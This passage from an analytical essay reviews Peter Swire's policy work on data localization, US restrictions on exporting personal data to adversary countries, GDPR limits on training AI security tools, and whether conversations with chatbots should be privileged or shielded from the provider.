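Swire and colleagues report 27 and 55 hours for the 80% mark and conclude that detection would take more than twice as long. Swire repeated "more than double" in a May 2026 article for the Cross-Border Data Forum. Their formula gives almost exactly double, both for the average and for the 80% mark. The difference is small, but the doubling follows directly from the assumption that half the sensors are no longer visible, and the model uses no data from real attacks.

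It also depends on the two groups being unable to warn each other. The attacker is still trying addresses in both groups, and will on average hit one of the 100,000 sensors after 16.7 hours, as before. If the group that detects the attack can tell the other which flaw to fix, nobody loses any time. That warning need not include personal data, although the attacker's IP address might count as personal data. A country that bans exports can also keep importing data from places that don't, unless they refuse to share with it. The delays in the table are therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

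### Thirteen of fourteen controls

The other study is about how organizations manage security. In *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) examined ISO 27002, an international code of security practice that accompanies the certification standard ISO 27001. For each of the 14 areas of security in the 2013 edition, which they call controls, they asked whether a ban on exporting personal data would interfere.

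Swire and his co-author found that a ban on sending data abroad would weaken 13 of the 14 areas of security they examined. Under such a ban, a manager abroad could not check which local employees had access to a system or had finished their security training. A company could not store backups abroad to protect them from an earthquake or an invading army. After a break-in, its best investigators might live abroad and be unable to see the evidence lawfully. The exception was physical security, since locks and guards are local anyway.

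Some of the 13 are weaker than others. On cryptography, the authors accept that encryption itself may not require any transfer of personal data. They include it because a company might have to log its messages to prove that it had exported nothing, which would rule out end-to-end encryption. Whether a company would need such logs depends on how strictly a regulator enforces the ban.

The 14 areas contained 114 separate measures, and an area counted as affected if there was trouble with just one of them, so "thirteen of fourteen" shows how widely the effects spread, not how serious they are. The authors still find compelling reasons to expect "significant cybersecurity harms" from hard localization, though they accept that a localization measure can help security in one way while harming it in another.

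Localization would also limit what organizations can buy or learn from others. Outside security suppliers had sales of roughly $300 billion in 2022, and many need deep access to a client's systems. In 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority ordered a government agency to stop using Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites from attack. The authors also cite about 200 comments sent to EU regulators on draft guidance about data transfers, and a quarter of those comments raised localization. Industry groups wrote many of the comments they cite, and the authors also cite their own.

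Neither study measures whether countries with localization laws suffer more or worse attacks. *Does Data Localization Adequately Balance Privacy and Security?* (2023), a Columbia University student report for the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines how such laws affect the sharing of threat information, which is only one part of defense. Comparing security across many countries would be a more direct test. American University's *Do data localization policies really improve cybersecurity outcomes?* (2026) describes a global dataset of localization laws that William Akoto, Samantha Bradshaw and Trey Herr have assembled for this purpose.

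The clearest real case is Ukraine's backup of government data. Ukrainian law barred government data from foreign cloud services until parliament changed it in February 2022, days before Russia invaded. Ministries then moved their records abroad, and an early Russian missile strike hit a government data center.

### The case for keeping data at home

Besides hackers, supporters of localization worry about foreign governments. A foreign government can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data, and good cyber defense can't prevent that. The government may also cut off a service during a political dispute. Relying on a few global suppliers is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. A ban on exporting personal data would not have prevented this, but a policy of building up local suppliers might have limited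 the damage. France's SecNumCloud certificate is a step toward such a policy. Cloud companies that want it must store data in the EU and limit foreign ownership.

Swire and Kennedy-Mayo reply that local suppliers take years to catch up and that attackers would target the country in the meantime. They think suppliers in China or another very large market might eventually catch up, but those in small countries could not. They also say that a general ban is too broad a response to surveillance, because foreign spies have little interest in much of the information that defenders share.

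That last argument supports an exemption for security data better than it supports free transfers of everything, because payroll files and medical records do little to help detect intruders. The paper suggests exemptions, such as letting a company send a problem to experts abroad when its local staff can't solve it. With a generous exemption, a country would avoid much of the harm the paper describes and could still keep most personal data at home.

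### Personal data as a dual-use technology

While Swire was warning other countries about localization, the United States began to restrict exports of its own citizens' data. In *Personal Data as a Dual-Use Technology*, Swire and Sacks (2026) are the first to examine these measures together. They argue that US law now treats personal data as a dual-use technology for the first time. Such technologies have both civilian and military uses, and a government may restrict their export for that reason.

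The military use of such data is mostly espionage. Sacks and Swire (2023) explain in *A Framework for Assessing U.S. Data Policy Toward China* that officials worry more about combinations of datasets than about any single one. Chinese intelligence might match location records bought from a broker with files it has already stolen to find an official who has a security clearance and something to hide. Data is also harder to control than a missile part, because a buyer can copy it, store it and find a use for it years later.

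The restrictions began with investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. In 2018 Congress told it to consider whether a deal would expose Americans' sensitive data. In IAPP's *Personal data as a dual-use technology*, an article for privacy professionals, Swire describes four cases:

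- Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, gave up its purchase of the money transfer firm MoneyGram in 2018 when it became clear that CFIUS would not approve. Press reports said China might use the records to find soldiers with money problems and blackmail them.
- The Chinese owner of Grindr, a dating app, sold its controlling stake.
- President Trump blocked a Chinese firm's acquisition of StayNTouch in 2020. The company made hotel software that held travel records and used facial recognition to identify guests.
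- Trump also ordered TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell its American business in 2020. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and no sale followed at the time.

An investment review can only stop the purchase of a company, and a foreign government that wants data can often buy the data instead. In April 2024 Congress passed two laws in the same legislative package. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act is the TikTok law. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFA) restricts data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. The Justice Department added its bulk data rule in January 2025.

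| | TikTok law | PADFA | Bulk data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Apps that a foreign adversary controls | Brokers' transfers of sensitive data | Deals that give access to large amounts of sensitive data, or to government-related data |
| Countries | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | The same four | The same four, plus Cuba and Venezuela |
| Minimum amount of data | None | None | Depends on the type of data |
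| Enforced by | Justice Department | Federal Trade Commission | Justice Department |

### One sale under the bulk data rule

Suppose a broker in Denver wants to sell a marketing firm in Shanghai the precise locations of 1,500 American phones. The rule forbids the sale because its threshold for location data is 1,000 devices. Removing the owners' names or encrypting the records makes no difference, because the rule is based on the premise that a government like China's could identify people anyway. The broker also can't split the sale into 800 phones in March and 700 in October, because the rule adds up a year's transactions between the same two parties.

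A sale of data from 900 phones would fall below the rule's threshold, but PADFA would still forbid it because that law applies to data about even one person. The rule's threshold for health data is 10,000 people, so a sale of 12,000 patients' records would break both the rule and PADFA.

The broker might instead hire a software contractor in Shanghai who can see the 1,500 phones' locations. The rule treats this as a "restricted" transaction and permits it if the broker follows federal security requirements. But it forbids some deals that don't look like sales. An American website may be engaging in "data brokerage" if it knowingly installs a tracking tool from a Chinese-owned social media app and so lets that app use visitors' data for targeted advertising.

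### Would it stop China?

On February 28, 2024, the day President Biden ordered the rule, Swire and Sacks (2024) predicted in *Limiting Data Broker Sales in the Name of U.S. National Security* that it would have "little to no national security upside". China could split a big purchase into many small ones, as money launderers do with bank deposits. It could buy through an American front company or a reseller in a third country. It could also buy types of data that the order left out and infer the sensitive facts from them. Swire and Sacks also doubted that the Justice Department was the right enforcer, because it had little experience regulating commercial privacy.

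The final rule partly addresses these doubts. It adds up a year's sales, which makes it harder to split up purchases, and it requires a broker that sells to other foreign buyers to forbid them by contract from reselling the data to a country of concern. But a buyer with several front companies can still divide its purchases among them, and the rule generally does not restrict sales to American companies.

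Swire and Sacks saw the data broker industry as the underlying problem. American brokers sell detailed location data on military personnel for a few cents per person. A ban on selling this data to China leaves it on the market, where China may still get it through a middleman or by hacking. Swire and Sacks preferred a national privacy law, which would also protect Americans from misuse of their data at home. They did expect the order to help by making brokers start checking who their customers are, as credit reporting agencies already do.

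They also warned that other governments would cite the American restrictions to justify their own localization laws. The United States had already withdrawn its proposals for free data flows from World Trade Organization negotiations in 2023. China, meanwhile, was loosening its data export rules to help its economy. Sacks calls this a "surprising convergence", although China still prohibits data exports by default, while the United States allows them.

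Two other law professors responded to the dual-use article at a November 2025 panel, recorded in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Personal Data as a Dual-Use Technology* (2025). Alex Joel of American University thought it reasonable to restrict purchases of data if the government already restricts investments that expose the same data. But he wanted the restrictions to be part of a broader strategy in which data moves freely among trusted countries and other countries know what they must change to join them. Anupam Chander of Georgetown University saw overreach, arguing that almost every product now contains a chip or an app, so national security "can swallow up nearly all modern trade".

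Swire placed himself and Sacks "exquisitely in the middle" and said that the case for regulation would be stronger at some times than others. That is reasonable, but it leaves open which facts would justify a restriction. Chander's concern is hard to answer without a test for this, because officials can describe a possible military use for almost any data.

It is still unclear how far the government will go in enforcing these limits. The Justice Department can seek civil and criminal penalties under the bulk data rule, which has applied in full since October 2025, but no major case has become public. Swire's slides for Alston & Bird mention a new enforcement letter from the Federal Trade Commission under PADFA. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025 because of the data the app collects, but Trump repeatedly suspended enforcement while he negotiated a sale. In January 2026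 ByteDance moved the American app into a joint venture in which it keeps a minority stake.

### Allies and adversaries

Swire criticizes localization abroad but partly accepts export limits at home, and he reconciles the two positions by distinguishing between allies and adversaries. His 2023 framework with Sacks includes a "Data Allies" model, under which data moves freely among democracies and other like-minded countries, with limits on transfers elsewhere. Swire and Sacks did not formally endorse the model, but it is close to what Swire has recommended since. In the May 2026 article *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows*, he calls for "aligned defenders" to share security data across borders. The distinction also makes practical sense, because a company that can't send its security records to Beijing can still manage its defenses from Atlanta or Dublin, whereas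 a German ban on all exports would rule out Atlanta too.

The distinction is harder to maintain when data can be resold. If a broker in an allied country can buy Americans' data and resell it, the American rule achieves little unless the ally adopts a similar one. The more seriously the United States takes the threat from China, the more it will have to either press its allies for similar rules or restrict the data it sends them.

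Countries may also disagree about which countries are "of concern." Swire and Sacks argue that the United States gains when American companies hold the world's data, partly because the government can collect it under Section 702. For many Europeans, that is the best reason to keep their data at home. They could use the same reasoning to treat the United States as a country of concern. Swire answers that democracies with legal safeguards against surveillance deserve trust that China does not. His two positions are consistent as long as the American safeguards hold, and in his brief on the oversight board he warned that one of those safeguards was in danger.

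## What does his work say about regulating AI?

Swire's writing on AI covers which data a company may use to train a security tool, how defenders can keep up with attackers who use AI, and who may read what people tell a chatbot. It does not present a general theory of AI regulation or address how to keep advanced systems under human control.

### ACME Cyber Sentinel and TechGuard

The most detailed of these works is "Legal Issues in Reconciling Data Protection, AI, and Cybersecurity under EU Law", which Swire published in the *Missouri Law Review* in 2024 with Iain Nash, DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo and Annie Antón. They imagined a security company, ACME Cyber Sentinel, and a client, TechGuard, and examined four ways ACME might use personal data. They considered each use first with both companies in the EU and then with ACME outside it.

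| What ACME does with the data | Lawful basis under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Protects TechGuard | Available |
| Pools data from many clients to look for new threats | Harder to find |
| Trains, tests and deploys AI security tools | Harder to find |
| Uses those AI tools to protect TechGuard | Available |

The GDPR requires any use of personal data to have a lawful basis, which is a legal ground such as consent or legitimate interest. Security companies can't easily avoid this requirement because their logs may contain personal data. MRU (2026), a regulatory analysis from Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania, lists examples including IP addresses, device identifiers and login records.

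Suppose a TechGuard employee in Vienna logs in from an unfamiliar laptop, and ACME checks whether an intruder has taken over the account. The GDPR requires TechGuard to keep personal data secure and allows it to hire a specialist to do so. As long as ACME follows TechGuard's instructions, it is a "processor" and relies on TechGuard's lawful basis.

Three months later, ACME adds the same login to the training data for a detector it plans to sell to 500 companies. ACME is now deciding what the data is for, which makes it a "controller" that needs its own lawful basis. Consent won't work, because employees can't freely refuse their employer and nobody can ask an unknown intruder. ACME can't rely on contract either, because it has a contract with TechGuard but none with the employee. Nor can it rely on legal obligation, because no general law requires it to build a better product.

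That leaves legitimate interest. ACME must show that its aim is lawful, that it needs this data to achieve it, and that the employee's rights don't outweigh it. A regulator might ask why ACME didn't remove the usernames or use artificial data. If the logs reveal something sensitive, such as an illness, legitimate interest isn't enough, and ACME also needs a separate exception.

If ACME moved to Atlanta, it would also need a legal way to receive the login from Vienna. Certification under the Data Privacy Framework would provide one, but ACME would still need a lawful basis for training on the login.

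TechGuard may therefore buy the best protection available, while its supplier struggles to justify using the data that would keep that protection up to date. The authors asked EU decision-makers to clarify the law. But the law makes this difficult for a good reason. If the promise of a better product were enough justification, any supplier could reuse its clients' data. The best argument for ACME is in the GDPR's preamble, which recognizes network security as a legitimate interest and explicitly mentions providers of security technology. However, the preamble covers only what is "strictly necessary and proportionate", and it is debatable whether that includes training a product for future customers.

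### What has changed since 2024

The EU's AI Act mostly adds duties and, according to its preamble, does not generally provide a legal ground for using personal data. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A tool used only for cybersecurity usually wouldn't be high-risk, but one that scored TechGuard's employees as possible insider threats might be, because it could count as a system for monitoring workers. MRU likewise concludes that the classification depends on a system's purpose and setting. ComplexDiscovery's *Ireland's AI Regulator Role Gets a Hard Look at Dublin Tech Summit* (2026) reported in May that a provisional deal would delay the high-risk duties until late 2027 and 2028, and that the GDPR was still the main constraint on AI for most organizations.

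AI training has become easier to justify under the GDPR. In October 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that a commercial interest can be a legitimate one, as Inside Privacy's *Five Key Takeaways from Recent EU Developments* (2024) explains. The case concerned the Dutch tennis association, which had sold members' details to sponsors. Wouter Seinen of the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that the ruling could still slow AI development, because the court also insisted on strict necessity and on considering what members could reasonably expect.

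Four days later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued its draft *Guidelines 1/2024*. The board called legitimate interest neither a "last resort" nor an automatic choice. CIPL (2024), a policy group with corporate members, objected that the board had read the preamble's passage on network security too narrowly. The board's opinion on AI models that December was more helpful to ACME. In it, the board accepted that legitimate interest can support training and gave better threat detection as an example of such an interest.

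The European Commission proposed going further in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would state in the GDPR that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, and would give people an unconditional right to object. In *Can the Digital Omnibus make data protection law AI-ready?*, Bassini and Firullo describe the proposal as under negotiation.

The Missouri article's warning is therefore less serious than it was. A company like ACME now has official support for its purpose, but it must still show that it needs the particular data and that employees' rights don't outweigh its interest.

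### Attacks within a day

Swire's more recent argument about AI and security deals with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In his May article for the Cross-Border Data Forum, Swire describes AI that finds flaws, writes working attacks and links them together with little human help. He reports that the average time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed attack on it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23.2 days in 2025 and 20 hours in 2026.

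He concludes that defenders urgently need data from other countries, and cites his earlier studies of detection and security controls to explain why some of that data must be personal. He makes the same case for fighting fraud, citing a 2025 survey in which most anti-fraud leaders at large financial institutions said that 50% to 70% of confirmed fraud involved cyber data.

The figures come from "The AI Vulnerability Storm", a briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) and other security groups. Its lead author, Gadi Evron, who runs a security company, said the team produced it in three days, according to MEA Tech Watch's *SANS Institute, Cloud Security Alliance, [un]prompted, and OWASP GenAI Security Project Release* (2026).

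The numbers are probably rough. The Machine Herald's *SANS, OWASP, and Cloud Security Alliance Issue Emergency Briefing* (2026), an AI-written news report, gives 2.3 years as the figure for 2019 and counts from a flaw's disclosure, which can come months after its discovery. AI Era's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, an online summary of the briefing's May 1 version, gives about nine hours for 2026, not 20. The comparison would also be biased if it grouped flaws by the year they became public. Attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018, but by April 2026 they had had at most a few months to exploit one from 2026, so the 2026 average could not yet include slow attacks.

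The trend toward faster attacks is probably real, but it supports repairing software faster more directly than sharing personal data, because a warning about a flaw need not contain any. Personal data matters more once intruders are inside and defenders must work out which accounts the intruders control. Swire's argument works if faster attacks let more intruders in before companies can repair their software, which is plausible, but the figures don't measure it.

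### A cybersecurity exception

Swire first proposes that governments add no new limits on sharing security data. He also wants regulators to weigh a transfer's benefits as well as its risks and, where necessary, to create a safe harbor for security data or exempt it from transfer limits. He would presumably exclude adversary countries.

An exemption would help the Atlanta team see the Vienna login, but ACME would still need a lawful basis to train on it. Including fraud data would make the exemption much broader, since fraud teams work with bank records and identity documents.

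Swire also urged Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which was due to expire in September 2026. The act protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of an attack with each other or the government, provided they first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Congress had already let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025. A lapse makes companies' lawyers more cautious, although it doesn't make sharing illegal. Renewal would not change European law, but the EU could likewise make removing unrelated personal information a condition of its own exemption.

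### Was Mythos "more of the same"?

Swire sounded calmer a month before the May article. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, he called Anthropic's announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said that many cybersecurity professors saw the model as "pretty much more of the same". He thought defenders should take it seriously but expected far less harm than in the worst-case scenarios. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Center, broadly agreed. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, though against very weak defenses. No model could complete those tasks before April 2025.

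These remarks don't contradict the May article. Swire said in April that Mythos would make it easier to turn a known flaw into an attack. But he also warned that security chiefs and vendors have "a rational incentive" to emphasize severe consequences. In May, he relied on a briefing from people in those jobs and didn't apply this warning to its figures.

The institute's results show that, in about a year, AI went from failing every expert-level task to succeeding most of the time. This fits the "more of the same" view, which Swire attributed to colleagues, only if "the same" means very fast progress.

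Swire's forecast of limited harm is harder to judge. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organizations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix flaws before others learned of them. Any lack of damage may therefore be due as much to this head start as to the model's limits.

### Reporting who trains AI

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Swire and Sacks objected a month later that the wording was far too broad. It covered activity that "could result" in a model with "potential capabilities" that "could be used" for attacks, at a time when almost every industry was developing AI. They expected customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia to turn to Chinese cloud companies. They also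 pointed out that good security practice often limits what a cloud company can see of its customers' work, but the company would have to look more closely to make the reports.

The objection about breadth is weaker than it first appears. The proposal left the technical test for a reportable model to the department, and President Biden's 2023 order, on which the reporting plan was based, set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any model was publicly known to have used. A Danish shipping company training a model to predict delays would have been far below that threshold. The concern about monitoring is stronger, because a cloud company would have to check the size of a customer's training run to know whether to report it.

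President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump signed in 2021.

Swire and Sacks doubted that those identity checks would work either. They cited a presidential advisory committee that had heard testimony from Swire. The committee concluded that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and could cause friction with allies, whose companies would face the same checks as Chinese ones.

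The committee's doubt applies less to AI training than to ordinary hacking. A hacker can rent a server for an hour under a false name, but training a leading model uses thousands of chips for weeks, which the data center's operator will notice.

### Should chatbot conversations be privileged?

Legal privilege lets people keep certain conversations, such as those with their lawyer, out of court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants similar protection for conversations with AI. OpenAI has an interest in this because a court ordered it to preserve users' chats, including deleted ones.

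In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, Swire said that companies always prefer rules that shield them from liability. He said privilege exists for doctors, lawyers and therapists because people need to speak honestly to them. He could imagine extending it to chatbots in "limited circumstances", after a "clear announcement" that the chatbot was acting as a doctor or lawyer. He called that very different from treating every exchange "like the most sensitive psychiatric conversation".

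The case for privilege is that people already confide in chatbots about illness, divorce and debt, and may stop if an opponent's lawyer can read what they wrote. The case against it, set out in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*, is that privilege normally belongs to a relationship with professional duties, and chatbot companies have no comparable duties. Courts can already demand diaries and messages to friends, however intimate. Hiding a chat from a judge is also hard to justify while the company uses it for training or advertising. And people might run damaging documents through a chatbot just to keep them out of court.

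Swire's narrower version avoids some of these problems, but it would be hard to apply to a conversation that moves from a rash to a custody dispute. It could also conflict with consumer protection. The American Psychological Association has urged Congress to stop AI from posing as a psychologist, so a chatbot might be forbidden to make the announcement that Swire's version requires. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, suggested protecting vetted systems that licensed professionals supervise. A human professional would then be responsible, but the privilege would not cover the ordinary chatbots most people use.

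American courts have so far relied on an older rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, the defendant had a lawyer but consulted the chatbot Claude on his own, and the court refused to protect the exchanges. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, courts protected AI-assisted work by people representing themselves. These rulings depend on how the person was preparing the case rather than on the role the chatbot announces, which is the basis of Swire's test.

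### Chats the provider cannot read

Technology may protect some conversations with AI before the law does. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a way to talk to its AI in WhatsApp that is meant to keep even Meta from reading the conversation. Christakis and Swire published an analysis within days and noted that they had not tested the technology.

An AI model of this size can't run on a phone, so the message has to reach a Meta server in a form the model can read. The phone first checks a cryptographic proof that the server is running the software Meta has published. It then encrypts the message and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the user's identity from Meta. A sealed area of the server's hardware decrypts the message, produces an answer, encrypts it, and erases both the message and the answer. Outside auditors found eight serious weaknesses, which Meta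 fixed before launch. Users still have to trust the chip makers, and trust Meta and the relay company not to combine what they know.

Christakis and Swire call this design the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption. Malwarebytes' *Meta's confusing new approach to chat privacy* is more skeptical. It dismisses "incognito" and "private" as marketing words and notes that Meta had just removed end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages. The removal is a good reason to doubt Meta's commitment to privacy, but it does not show that the new design fails.

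The design has drawbacks. The model can still refuse a dangerous request, and safety software inside the sealed area can block one, but no employee can review the conversation or alert the police unless the user reports it. The chatbot also retains nothing after the session ends.

Christakis and Swire point out a less obvious effect on liability. Families of victims of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have sued OpenAI over what it allegedly knew from the attacker's chats. A company that can't read conversations knows much less, so it can be held liable for less. Christakis and Swire suggest judging such companies on how they design their safety systems, since nobody can review individual chats. That would work only if outsiders could test those systems, because the company's records would no longer show when they had failed.

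The authors also apply Swire's "golden age of surveillance" argument to these chats, saying that police still have location records, contacts and much else. The argument is weaker here than for messages between people. When two suspects write to each other, police can seize either phone or persuade one of them to talk. An incognito chat normally leaves no copy on the phone, and there is no second person to question.
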